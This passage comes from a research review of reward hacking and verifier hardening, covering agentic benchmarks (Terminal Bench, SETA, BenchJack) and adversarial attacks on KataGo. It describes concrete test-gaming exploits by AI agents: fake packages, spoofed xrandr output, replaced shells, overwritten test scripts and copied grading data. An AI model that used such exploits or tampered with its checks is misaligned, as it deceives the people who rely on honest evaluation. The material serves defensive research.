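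SETA task 1219 shows why one patch per task is often too few. The agent has to set up a virtual display so that browser tests can take screenshots at three resolutions. Attackers passed the verifier in three independent ways:

- They built empty packages with the names of the required driver and utilities, and the package manager listed them as installed.
- They started a dummy process with a display server's command line, and wrote marker files so that the startup script appeared to have worked.
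- They replaced xrandr, the command that reports the available resolutions, with a script that printed the three expected lines.

A patch that checks whether xrandr is genuine leaves the other two exploits open, so an attacker can switch to one of those without searching for the nearest unblocked strategy. A verifier that took the screenshots itself would be harder to fool, but it would have to run in a container that the agent has already changed, and the agent could replace the screenshot program too.

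### Patches inside the agent's container

Zhong and colleagues ran their hacker-fixer loop on 77 Terminal Bench tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash as hacker, fixer and solver. The hacker could read the verifier in the first eight of up to ten attack rounds, and fixers shared patches for the common test code. The held-out exploiter was again the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could not read the verifier. On each task, it made three attacks without hints, one attack for each of eight exploits that human researchers had published, and three honest attempts.

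| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original verifiers | Patched verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Unhinted attacks, per attempt | 39% | 17% |
| Unhinted attacks, per task | 56% | 30% |
| Attacks with human-devised exploits, per attempt | 50% | 39% |
| Honest attempts | 76% | 65% |

The patches worked much better against attacks devised by a model than against those devised by people. All eight human exploits take over something the verifier relies on. One replaces the shell, the program that runs the test scripts, with a version that writes a passing score and exits. Another leaves a background process running that waits for the test script to appear and then overwrites it. This second exploit succeeded in 87% of attempts before the patches and 73% after.

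Flash's fixer could edit the scripts and the files that define the container, but the scripts still ran inside the container after the agent had worked there. If the agent has replaced the shell, none of the script's new checks will run. A patch can test whether the shell is genuine, but that test also depends on programs the agent may have replaced.

When Flash attacked blind, the resulting patches cut Gemini's unhinted success from 42% to 22%, nearly as low as with verifier access. But Gemini's success with the human exploits rose from 52% to 56%, or from 43% to 51% counting only attempts that a judge confirmed as cheating. Only the second increase is statistically significant. Retesting with an unhinted model would have missed this effect. Zhong and colleagues think that a blind Flash never tried to replace system programs, so its patches did not cover such attacks, and that the shell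 code the patches added gave the human exploits more to take over. The overfitting here is worse than on KernelBench, because the patches seem to have made a second kind of attack somewhat easier.

The patches also lowered the pass rate for honest solutions by 11 percentage points, even though a solver had tested each patch. On a task about debugging a logistic regression, a fixer added a test that compared the program's gradients with a reference. The test caught attackers who had only set the "converged" flag, but it also rejected honest solvers who had added regularisation, a common penalty on large coefficients that changes the gradients. A solver that makes one attempt per patch will often miss that the patch rejects some honest solutions.

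Patching the test scripts could not have fixed some of the tasks. In one, the agent must destroy a file by overwriting it several times, but from inside the container the result looks the same as if the agent had only deleted the file.

### Moving the verifier out of reach

As on KernelBench, Zeng and colleagues separated the verifier from the agent before they patched anything. On terminal tasks, this takes four steps:

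1. They run the task's reference solution in a disposable container and record which files it changes.
2. From those changes they derive a list of the files that count as the agent's output.
3. They build a second container from the task's original, untouched system and put the verifier in it.
4. When an agent finishes, they copy only the listed files into the second container, and the verifier runs there.

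A replaced shell or a waiting background process normally stays in the first container. The initial list usually includes the agent's whole working directory, so the loop can still narrow it. GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker model than any of the held-out attackers, then served as the hacker for up to 15 rounds. It could read the current verifier and the list, and the fixer could edit both, as well as the agent's environment.

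Three held-out models attacked 102 Terminal Bench tasks and 155 SETA tasks, with three attempts per task under each condition. Each cell lists the success rate per attempt for the original verifier, the separated verifier and the final patched one.

| Tasks and model | Blind attacks | Blind attacks with hints | Verifier-aware attacks | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench, GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% → 19.9% → 7.8% | 88.2% → 3.9% → 2.3% | 82.4% → 89.9% → 49.3% | 90.5% → 91.2% → 92.5% |
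| Terminal Bench, Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 30.1% → 12.1% | 95.4% → 18.3% → 5.2% | 99.3% → 96.1% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 94.4% → 91.2% |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 19.9% → 8.2% | 23.2% → 3.3% → 1.0% | 83.3% → 78.4% → 40.2% | 80.7% → 81.4% → 79.1% |
| SETA, GPT-5.6-Sol | 69.0% → 46.9% → 20.2% | 93.1% → 3.0% → 1.9% | 80.6% → 86.5% → 66.2% | 94.2% → 91.2% → 90.3% |
| SETA, Claude Opus 5 | 90.1% → 62.8% → 35.1% | 98.7% → 39.1% → 15.9% | 98.9% → 95.1% → 74.2% | 95.3% → 96.3% → 90.3% |
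| SETA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.2% → 63.2% → 27.5% | 37.8% → 7.3% → 3.2% | 92.9% → 86.7% → 71.8% | 92.5% → 92.5% → 84.5% |

The hints describe the same eight human exploits as in June. Separation nearly eliminated them before Luna had found any holes. Afterwards, hinted attacks did worse than unhinted ones for every model, probably because the hinted attackers tried methods that no longer worked. The fall from 95.4% to 5.2% for Opus is good evidence that those eight exploits are mostly closed, but it gives little information about other exploits.

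To find out which parts of the method mattered, Zeng and colleagues repeated the Terminal Bench run, removing or replacing one part at a time, and attacked each result with Opus 5.

| Configuration | Blind | Hinted | Verifier-aware | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original verifiers | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separation, no patches | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| 15 rounds, no separation | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
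| Separation and 15 rounds (the full method) | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Full method, but the hacker cannot read the verifier | 25.8% | 15.7% | 91.2% | 93.8% |
| Full method, but the file list never changes | 24.2% | 14.1% | 86.6% | 93.8% |
| Full method, but no validation of patches | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% | 71.2% |
| Separation and one repair, validated | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| Separation and one repair, not validated | 18.6% | 8.8% | 72.5% | 83.0% |

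Fifteen rounds of patching without separation reduced blind success to about the level that separation alone had achieved at the start. But the success rate of the human exploits was still 82.0% after that patching, compared with 18.3% under separation alone. Those exploits replace different programs, so a fixer working inside the shared container has to block them one by one, and the next attacker can choose a program nobody has thought of. They all depend on the verifier using programs that the agent could change, and separation removes that dependence.

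The list of files is a whitelist of the kind Yudkowsky recommended, and an honest solution fails if it needs a file that isn't on the list.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested similar measures on models that nobody had told to cheat. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to filter a 50 MB log for certain records, but it copied the answers from a folder of grading data it found in its workspace. After Thaman removed the folder, o3 solved the task honestly. Across the benchmark, such restrictions on the agent's environment cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without lowering the share of tasks solved.

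Separation alone did little to stop an attacker who could read the verifier. Opus still succeeded in 96.1% of attempts, and Sol did better than before. The verifier still has to check the agent's submission, and often has to run it. On SETA tasks, submitted programs called the verifier's own function for computing the correct answer, replaced its interpreter, or hijacked a command it used for cleanup.

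Patching without separation did no better, at 92.8%, but combining the two reduced the rate to 63.1%. This is probably because an attacker who knows the scripts can bypass any check in a shared container by replacing something the scripts depend on. Separation prevents this, so the attacker has to defeat the checks themselves, and improving them starts to help.

### One large repair or many small ones

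Developers could save effort by collecting many attacks first and writing one thorough patch for all of them. Zeng and colleagues tried this on the same 102 tasks. The hacker attacked each separated verifier up to 45 times, stopping once it had 15 successful exploits, and the fixer then made a single repair.

The paper's text compares the 63.1% success rate of verifier-aware attacks against the full method with their 72.5% success rate against an unvalidated single repair, which also rejected many more honest solutions. The validated single repair is a closer match to the full method, and Opus succeeded in 83.3% of attempts against it.

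Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair, because the full method used more computation. They estimate that its model costs were about $153 for the 105 tasks they started with, compared with $25 for the single repair. But the number of attacks can't explain the gap. After two rounds, with at most six attacks per task, the repeated method had reduced verifier-aware success to 76.8% and blind success to 18.3%, while honest attempts succeeded 92.8% of the time.

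A task from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, suggests why the order matters. The agent had to correct a calculation in the library. The first list of files included the whole working directory, so a submission could bring its own tests and overwrite the real ones. The fixer limited the list to the one file that needed correcting and added tests that the agent could not touch. Luna then changed tactics several times:

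- It replaced the function that the tests used to compare results, which came from the numerical library NumPy, with one that never reported an error. The fixer wrote a separate comparison function.
- Its submitted code looked up which program was calling it, found the new function there and overwrote that too. The fixer wrote the comparison directly into the tests, which left no function to replace.
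- It then made up answers for the particular test cases, skipped tests, and ended the program early. The fixer added an independent check of the answers and required every test to finish.

The single repair also added protected tests, but it kept NumPy's comparison function. Presumably no attacker had needed to tamper with that function while overwriting the tests was so easy. Fifteen attacks on an unchanged verifier can all exploit its easiest flaw, leaving the harder ones hidden until someone fixes it. Opus later attacked both versions with access to the source. It beat the single repair in all three attempts and the repeated repair in none.

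But later rounds helped less. Opus's verifier-aware success rate fell from 96.1% after separation to 76.8% by round 2, 72.9% by round 5, 67.0% by round 10 and 63.1% by round 15. The last five rounds lowered it by an average of about 0.8 percentage points each. At that pace, it would take about 80 more rounds to reach zero. The success rate of Opus's blind attacks fell even more slowly, from 13.1% to 12.1% over the last ten rounds.

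Rounds helped much less when Luna could not read the verifier. Opus's blind success fell from 30.1% to 24.2% by round 5, was still 24.2% at round 10, and ended at 25.8%, compared with 12.1% when Luna could read the verifier. Verifier-aware attacks still worked 91.2% of the time. The run cost only about $56, which suggests that on many tasks Luna soon failed three times in a row and the loop stopped. As on KernelBench, the blind hacker stopped finding exploits while many remained. Because access to the source led to better patches even against blind attackers, developers have reason to show it to their hacker even if no real attacker will ever see it.

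### Three checks on every patch

Zeng and colleagues put each patch through the same three gates as on KernelBench: a reviewer, a replay of saved honest solutions, and a new solver. The reviewer rejects patches that weaken the checks, hide the tests, or demand more numerical precision than the benchmark does. If the new solver's solution passes and the system can replay it, it is saved too. When a patch fails, the fixer is told why and tries again.

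The last gate, in which a new solver attempts the task, can catch problems that replaying stored solutions misses. On a task to build a command-line image classifier, the fixer narrowed the list of files, and all 11 stored solutions still passed. The new solver's solution failed because its program was in two parts, one of which was not on the list. The fixer added that file and kept its other defences, and the next version passed.

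Without any gates, honest success fell to 71.2%, with most of the loss occurring by round 2. As with the raw KernelBench verifiers, the lower attack rates in that run therefore don't show that the verifier improved.

The individual gates overlap. Dropping only replay reduced honest success to 87.6%, but dropping only the new solver or only the reviewer left it at 91% or more. Oddly, verifier-aware success was higher in both of those runs, at 73.2% and 66.3%. Variation between runs may explain some of this.

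The gates also seem to protect some styles of solution better than others. The solutions on file came from weaker models, and the tasks were ones that Luna could solve. On SETA, patching after separation lowered honest success by 0.9 percentage points for Sol, which belongs to Luna's family. The drop was 6.0 points for Opus and 8.0 for Gemini. On Terminal Bench, Sol gained slightly and the other two lost two to three points. On KernelBench, all three lost about the same amount. Patches that reject honest solutions in unfamiliar styles were a severe problem in the June experiments. The gates have greatly reduced this problem but probably not eliminated it.

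### Can a weaker model protect a verifier from stronger ones?

Zeng and colleagues conclude that a weak model, given enough rounds, can prepare verifiers for stronger ones. They call this *weak-to-strong* hardening.

The Terminal Bench figures support them in one respect, because blind success fell about equally for models from different developers. Between separation and the final patches, it fell in relative terms by 61% for Sol, 60% for Opus and 59% for Gemini. If Luna's patches had mainly blocked exploits typical of its own model family, Sol should have lost more than the others. On SETA the falls were 57%, 44% and 56%, so Opus lost less there, but Gemini lost nearly as much as Sol. A hacker that can read the verifier seems to find many holes that other developers' models also use.

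For Opus on Terminal Bench, separation accounted for 40 of the 58 percentage points by which blind success fell. Separation is automatic, but it does not depend on the weak model's skill at finding exploits, and a developer could apply it without running the loop.

Attacks still often succeed after the repairs, especially when the attacker knows the checks. Such attackers succeeded on 40% to 63% of attempts on Terminal Bench and 66% to 74% on SETA. With three attempts, each model found a working exploit on 59% to 72% of the Terminal Bench tasks and 83% to 87% of the SETA tasks. Even without seeing the checks, Opus found one on half of the SETA tasks.

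Across all three collections, including KernelBench, Opus originally found blind exploits on 295 tasks. After hardening, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of these, though three failures are weak evidence about any one task.

On SETA task 1301, the patches written against Luna's exploits held against all three of Opus's verifier-aware attacks, but only after Luna had got past several earlier versions. The agent had to repair a program that shuts down its workers, by force if they ignore a request to stop. Each of Luna's exploits looked more like the real task than the one before. Luna first faked the log entries that showed the workers stopping. When the fixer began watching the actual processes, Luna rewrote the worker that ignored stop requests so that it stopped when asked. It then started impostor processes with the right names, and later generated replacement workers that imitated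 the tested behaviour. The fixer finally made the original workers impossible to modify.

That tendency also complicates the scoring. An attack counted as successful only if it earned the reward and GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as judge, agreed that it was cheating. This rule is needed because models told to cheat sometimes solve the task instead. But if the exploits that survive patching resemble honest work, the judge may miss more of them, and the final success rates would be too low. Another complication is that Sol judged its own attacks.

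The June paper gives some reassurance because Zhong and colleagues published results for Gemini with and without a judge. Gemini's unhinted success rate fell from 39% to 17% by the verifier's score alone and from 32% to 13% with the judge. The October tables contain only judged rates. For the original audit, people checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed exploit and found no mistakes, but they checked only whether the judge had flagged honest work as cheating, not whether it had missed any exploits.

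Zeng and colleagues suggest using their method during reinforcement learning but leave the experiment to future work. Their attackers, like those in June, never learned from the reward. SETA is meant to supply training environments, and many of its tasks still have a hole that a blind model can find in three tries. Luna is also not much older than the models it defended against. The results support a claim about stronger models of the same period. Applying them to later models, or to a model that trains against the verifier, is an extrapolation.

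### BenchJack

Hardening can look more complete when the exploiter used during patching is also used for the final test, as in the patching experiments in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Their system, BenchJack, uses a coding agent to audit a whole benchmark. It first maps how the benchmark runs and where material from the tested agent reaches the verifier. It then searches the code for eight kinds of flaw, such as answers the tested agent can access or a verifier that trusts files that agent could have written. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point, using only information and actions available to a tested model.

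BenchJack audited ten popular benchmarks and reported 219 flaws. On nine of the ten, it achieved a nearly perfect score without solving a single task. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software bugs, it did this with nine lines of code that made the testing tool report every test as passed.

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent patch each benchmark against the exploit BenchJack had found. When they replayed the old exploit, its success rate fell to nearly zero on almost every benchmark. When they let BenchJack search again, its success rate stayed below half the original on only four of the patched benchmarks. Terminal Bench and SWE-bench Verified remained highly vulnerable. They attribute this to designs that put the agent and verifier in the same environment, which a patch to the code cannot undo. This agrees with the run in which Luna patched Terminal Bench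 for 15 rounds without separating the agent from the verifier, and 82% of hinted attacks still succeeded.

Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle for three rounds on the four benchmarks that had held up best (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro). The share of tasks BenchJack could exploit fell below 10% on all four and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, which they describe as fully patched.

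In both experiments, BenchJack itself attacked the benchmark again after each patch. It searched afresh each time, which is a much better test than replaying the old exploit. But no other model, audit system or person attacked the patched versions, and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, powered both BenchJack and the agent that wrote the patches. The two zeros mean that BenchJack found no more exploits, which is also what the label "robust" meant on the KernelBench task where Opus 4.7 went on to cheat in 61% of its attempts. The published charts show only exploit rates, so a patch that also blocked honest agents would look like a success.

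## Go: KataGo after its known weakness was trained away

The exploiters in the benchmark experiments each made a few attempts and never learned from the score. In research on the board game Go, exploiters trained for hundreds or thousands of GPU-days against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Between 2022 and 2024, outside researchers kept finding new ways to defeat KataGo as its developer repeatedly repaired it.

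Go players take turns placing stones on a board, usually with 19 × 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

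### The cyclic attack

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an exploiter, which they call an *adversary*, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network about any position but could not read the network's weights.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and under the scoring rules in use KataGo got no points for territory that still contained enemy stones. The researchers then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. When they repeated the training against the repaired program, the adversary learned a completely different attack.

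In this *cyclic attack*, the adversary builds a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the group inside it first, but its network typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The adversary loses to human amateurs, yet it won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million visits, a search that takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack from the game records. He then used it without computer help to win over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

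### Adding the attack to KataGo's training

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, examined whether simple defences could remove the weakness. They had good reasons to expect Go to be easier to defend than most domains. KataGo already plays far better than people do, and an opponent can only place a stone or pass. Go is also zero-sum, so in principle a program can resist every attack without playing worse in ordinary games. The defenders also had a clear first target, because even novices can learn to recognise the ring and break it.

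KataGo learns by playing against itself. In December 2022, after an early version of the cyclic attack had become public, KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of these games to start from hand-written positions in which the attack was already under way. Go players online found more such positions, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues call this *positional adversarial training*. It worked well against the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network at 32 visits.

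Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the patched networks, and it began to win again. Tseng and colleagues continued this work with later networks.

| KataGo network | Adversary | Adversary's win rate, with KataGo's visits in brackets |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the patches | Original cyclic | 97% (4,096), 72% (10 million) |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 47% (4,096), 17.5% (100,000) |
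| December 2023 | "Continuous" cyclic | 91% (512), 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% (512) |
| May 2024 | "Big" cyclic | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |

The adversaries used 600 visits throughout. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 network needs only 64 visits to outplay any human, so every budget in the table is enough for superhuman play.

The continuous adversary got its name because Tseng and colleagues kept updating its opponent to the latest KataGo network over several months. The adversary nearly always built the same shape inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the patches had blocked many versions of the attack, so the adversary had to specialise in one that still worked.

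The gift adversary started from an early stage of the original adversary's training, before it had learned the cyclic attack. It gets KataGo to place two stones where the adversary can capture them, for no benefit. KataGo cannot then take one stone back, because that would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, which the rules forbid. The adversary uses the delay to rescue a group that should have died. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a marker for moves that the rule makes illegal.

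The gift attack's success fell sharply above about 1,024 visits. The patches probably did not create the weakness, since Wu found that older networks also misjudge the positions involved. But the gift adversary won no games against the June 2022 network, even at 4 visits, so it had apparently learned to exploit habits particular to the December 2023 network.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Retesting with only the known attacks would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved. Tseng and colleagues instead took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for another 293 GPU-days (days of computing on one NVIDIA V100). This produced the big adversary, which builds a larger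 ring. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training.

The big adversary also beat the older December 2023 network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the continuous adversary. So an attack with a larger ring would probably have worked before the February patch too, but the continuous adversary had not found it. That adversary had trained for longer, but Tseng and colleagues guess that it had settled by chance on a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve. The larger ring was also easier for people to build. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that Pelrine needed over 20 attempts to win with the continuous attack at 512 visits, but won on his third attempt with the big attack at 4,096.

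*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the study, reports in its introduction that further training brought the adversary's win rate "from 0% back up to 92%". The sentence doesn't specify the network or the search budget, but it puts the attack's compute at 8% of the defence's. That matches the big adversary, which trained for 1,448 GPU-days beyond the original one, while KataGo trained for about 18,400 GPU-days between the start of the patches and May 2024. The search budget was presumably below 4,096 visits, since this adversary won only 75% of games at that budget. The 2024 version has 91% in the same place, which is the continuous adversary's result against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

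The May 2024 network is the newest that either version tested. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, so these win rates may not apply to current ones.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu added attack positions by hand, and only after outsiders had found the attacks. Tseng and colleagues also tried *iterated adversarial training*, in which a defender and an adversary train in turn. They started with the unpatched June 2022 network and the original adversary. In each round:

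1. The defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, which preserved its general skill. This step ended when its win rate stopped rising.
2. The adversary then trained against the new defender, which used more and more search as the adversary improved.

| Round | Defender's training (GPU-days) | Adversary's training (GPU-days) | Most visits the adversary trained against |
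|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Each defender quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. The final defender also beat all the earlier adversaries. But the ninth adversary, which then trained against this defender, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

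The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly whenever the defender used at least 16 visits, so under a stopping rule like the KernelBench loop's, the defender might have passed as robust after round 5. But the ninth adversary beat every defender in the series, even at 4,096 visits. The earlier adversaries had probably trained too little, or had spent their training refining the first attack that partly worked.

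Tseng and colleagues also trained two held-out exploiters, which played only against the final defender. One won 81% of games at 512 visits after 1,401 GPU-days of training, just under 5% of the compute used to train the defender. They called it the atari adversary because it leaves many of its stones in *atari*, one move from capture. It gets the defender to form a ring whose parts connect through "bamboo joints", pairs of stones that an opponent normally cannot separate. Finally, it threatens to split one of these joints. The defender protects the joint when it needs to capture some of the stones in atari instead, and it loses the whole ring.

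The other held-out exploiter, the stall adversary, passes for its first few moves and then builds a different ring. It won 91% of games at 512 visits. Both exploiters won far fewer games against a longer search, 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits.

At high search, the most dangerous exploiter was the in-loop one, trained for one more round after the last patch. On KernelBench, a model from another developer exposed what the in-loop hacker had missed, but here the defender had mainly overfitted to the attacks its own opponent had used so far. Training that opponent further was enough to reveal the failure. The comparison with the held-out exploiters is somewhat unfair because the ninth adversary had far more training, 7,337 GPU-days in total.

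The ninth adversary's attack also worked on the December 2023 KataGo network, which it had never trained against and which had been patched using hand-written positions rather than these rounds. It won 66% of games against that network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096.

The defender lost some general strength in the process. With both programs at 4,096 visits, it lost 66% of games to the unpatched network it had started from. The loss of strength was small, since the defender was still far stronger than any human, but it corresponds to a fall in a verifier's benign solve rate.

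### A different kind of network

Cyclic attacks also work on several other strong Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. These programs are known or likely to use convolutional neural networks, which combine information from small areas of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group will survive, and that this method fails for large groups. If he was right, using a different kind of network might help more than adding positions to the training data.

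To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, a network that can directly relate distant parts of the board. They estimated that it played at the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. But the original adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After a further 409 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. It also did very well against a small convolutional program trained in the same way, so its attack was not specific to transformers.

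The result is strong evidence against Wu's explanation, though a much deeper transformer might still do better. It doesn't show how the patches would affect a transformer, because the one tested never trained on cyclic positions.

Adding positions to a program's training can sometimes repair a weakness. The transformer's one loss to a professional was to Ryan Li, who played a notoriously difficult opening called the Flying Dagger, which the transformer misplayed. Early versions of KataGo had the same problem, and adding positions from the opening to their training eventually corrected it. An opening repeats much the same moves in the same corner, so a set of examples can cover most of what a program will face, but a ring can have almost any size and shape and appear anywhere on the board.

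### Why the defences did not generalise

Tseng and colleagues draw attention to two gaps, the poor generalisation of defences and the lack of diversity in training.

Over the nine rounds, the adversaries built rings of different sizes in different places, with different shapes inside them. These differences matter little to a person, who can almost always win by capturing the inside group in time, so someone who knows how to beat one cyclic attack can probably beat them all. The defenders trained on many examples of each version but did not learn a defence that worked against the next.

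The patches did at least affect the relevant part of the network. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The activity differed mainly in a few channels of one layer. Adversarial training had changed the activity of those channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

The diversity gap arises because KataGo learns through self-play, where its only opponent has the same strength and blind spots. If neither side ever tries to capture a large ring, the training games can't correct how the network evaluates rings. Tseng and colleagues consider this a likely cause of the weakness because convolutional networks don't seem to explain it, but they did not test the idea directly. They suggest training against a more varied set of opponents, or updating the program while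 an adversary is still learning to beat it.

FAR AI, the institute behind much of this work, summarized it in *Beyond the Board* (2024). In the comments, a KataGo developer pointed out that the atari attack and the attack on the transformer were both still cyclic, and doubted that the particular variant an adversary finds means much. On this view, the patches have only partly fixed one large weakness, and each new adversary exploits what remains. This fits the big adversary's success against the older network. It also suggests that a single improvement in how programs judge rings could stop many variants. The gift attack is a separate problem because it involves no ring.

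### What an attack costs

The usual measure in the study is the adversary's training compute as a share of all the compute used to develop the program it attacks. By this measure, attacks appear to need relatively little compute. The share was about 10% for the original adversary, 6% for the gift adversary, 9% for the big adversary and 26% for the ninth adversary in the rounds.

The atari adversary's 1,401 GPU-days are about 5% of the final defender's total of 28,296, but 21,681 of that total went into teaching the unpatched KataGo network to play Go. The remaining 6,600 or so went into the original adversary and the rounds of attack and defence. The atari adversary used about 21% as much compute as that remainder.

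The patches took much less compute than the attacks. Over the nine rounds, the defender's training took 282 GPU-days and the adversary's took 5,114, about 18 times as much. KataGo's own patches probably took relatively little compute too. If games from cyclic positions made up even half a percent of its training from December 2022 to May 2024, they would account for about 90 GPU-days, while the big adversary needed 1,448 beyond the original attack.

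A known attack therefore takes few resources to block, and most of the effort goes into finding the next one. If the developers look for it themselves, they have to develop attacks as well as patches. If they stop looking, an outsider needs to find only one attack that still works. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, and they want faster attack methods so that developers could build such a collection.

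The defences did make attacks harder when the program searched for longer. The original adversary quickly went from succeeding at low search budgets to succeeding at high ones. Against the final defender, the atari adversary needed slightly more than four times the compute to do as well at 1,024 visits as at 256, and its progress then stalled. The defences gave no such protection at low search budgets. After 500 GPU-days, the atari adversary was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the unpatched network.

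The stall at high search is weak evidence that training the adversary further would fail. The original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high search, and the ninth adversary showed that this defender could lose at 65,536 visits. Wang and colleagues thought that much more adversarial training of KataGo might make exploiting it take too much compute. The later results don't rule this out, but they show that the training done by mid-2024 was not enough.

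### From a player to a specification

In Go, the developers were patching a player, KataGo. The rules already defined a win exactly, so an adversary that captured a ring of stones won legitimately. KataGo itself is the closest comparison to a verifier, and the adversary's strategy is the exploit, because it beats KataGo without the skill that should require.

The Go experiments help show what happens when the exploiter learns from the score, which the benchmark experiments left open. Each patch looked successful when the old attacks were replayed, but the attackers regained high win rates after further training on the outcomes of games. By analogy, a policy that trains against a patched verifier could recover in the same way.

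The comparison with KataGo fits learned verifiers better than written ones. KataGo's network learned from the positions Wu added to its training which other positions to treat the same way, whereas a condition in a test script applies only where it was written to apply. The rule against early passing was a written condition, and it stopped the passing trick completely because Wang and colleagues could define when a pass was safe. Verifiers for open-ended work often lack such a definition. KataGo's patches also helped most when it searched for longer, but these verifiers usually can't improve their judgement that way.

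While training the gift adversary, Tseng and colleagues patched its reward twice. The adversary was prolonging many games to the 900-move limit, when the training program scored the unfinished board, so it could get credit for a position that it would have lost if play had continued. They changed the reward to count such games as losses, worth −1, and the share that reached the limit fell from 59% to 22%. But the reward also depended on the margin, and an ordinary defeat could score as low as −1.35, so stalling still scored better when the adversary was losing badly. They lowered the score for reaching the limit to −1.6, and the share fell to zero. They tested this repair only on the adversary in training.

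## Image classifiers: robustness to the attack used in training

Finding a new way to beat KataGo could take hundreds of GPU-days, but attacking an image classifier can take a fraction of a second. Developers can therefore create new attacks at every step of training, and other researchers can easily attack the result. Both groups have been doing this for about a decade.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier misclassifies it. The usual rule for images lets each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by at most a small amount ε. People generally can't see a change of 8, but much smaller changes are enough to fool an ordinary network. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 30.8% at ε = 2.

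The cheapest attack is the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM). It calculates how the classifier's loss (its error, as measured in training) changes with each colour value, and moves every value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, *θ* the network's weights and *L* the loss. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) is a slower, stronger attack. It usually starts from a random point within the permitted range and takes many small steps of the same kind, returning to the edge of the range whenever a step leaves it.

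### Training as a min-max problem

*Adversarial training* means training a network on the attacks an adversary finds against it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* ∈ *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

where *S* is the set of permitted perturbations and E is the average over images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the developer's. If the whole expression is close to zero, almost nothing in *S* fools the network, whichever attack someone uses.

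Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers substitute the output of some attack *A*. Since *A* produces one of the permitted perturbations, it can only underestimate the maximum:

*L*(*θ*, *x* + *A*(*x*), *y*) ≤ max over *δ* ∈ *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*)

Training lowers the left-hand side. The developers hope that the right-hand side falls with it, but training can also widen the gap by making *A*, the in-loop exploiter, worse at finding the perturbations that would fool the network. The training loss does not distinguish between these outcomes. A network that only makes *A* worse is itself exploiting the training objective, because it gets a low loss without becoming robust.

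### Networks that spoiled the attack

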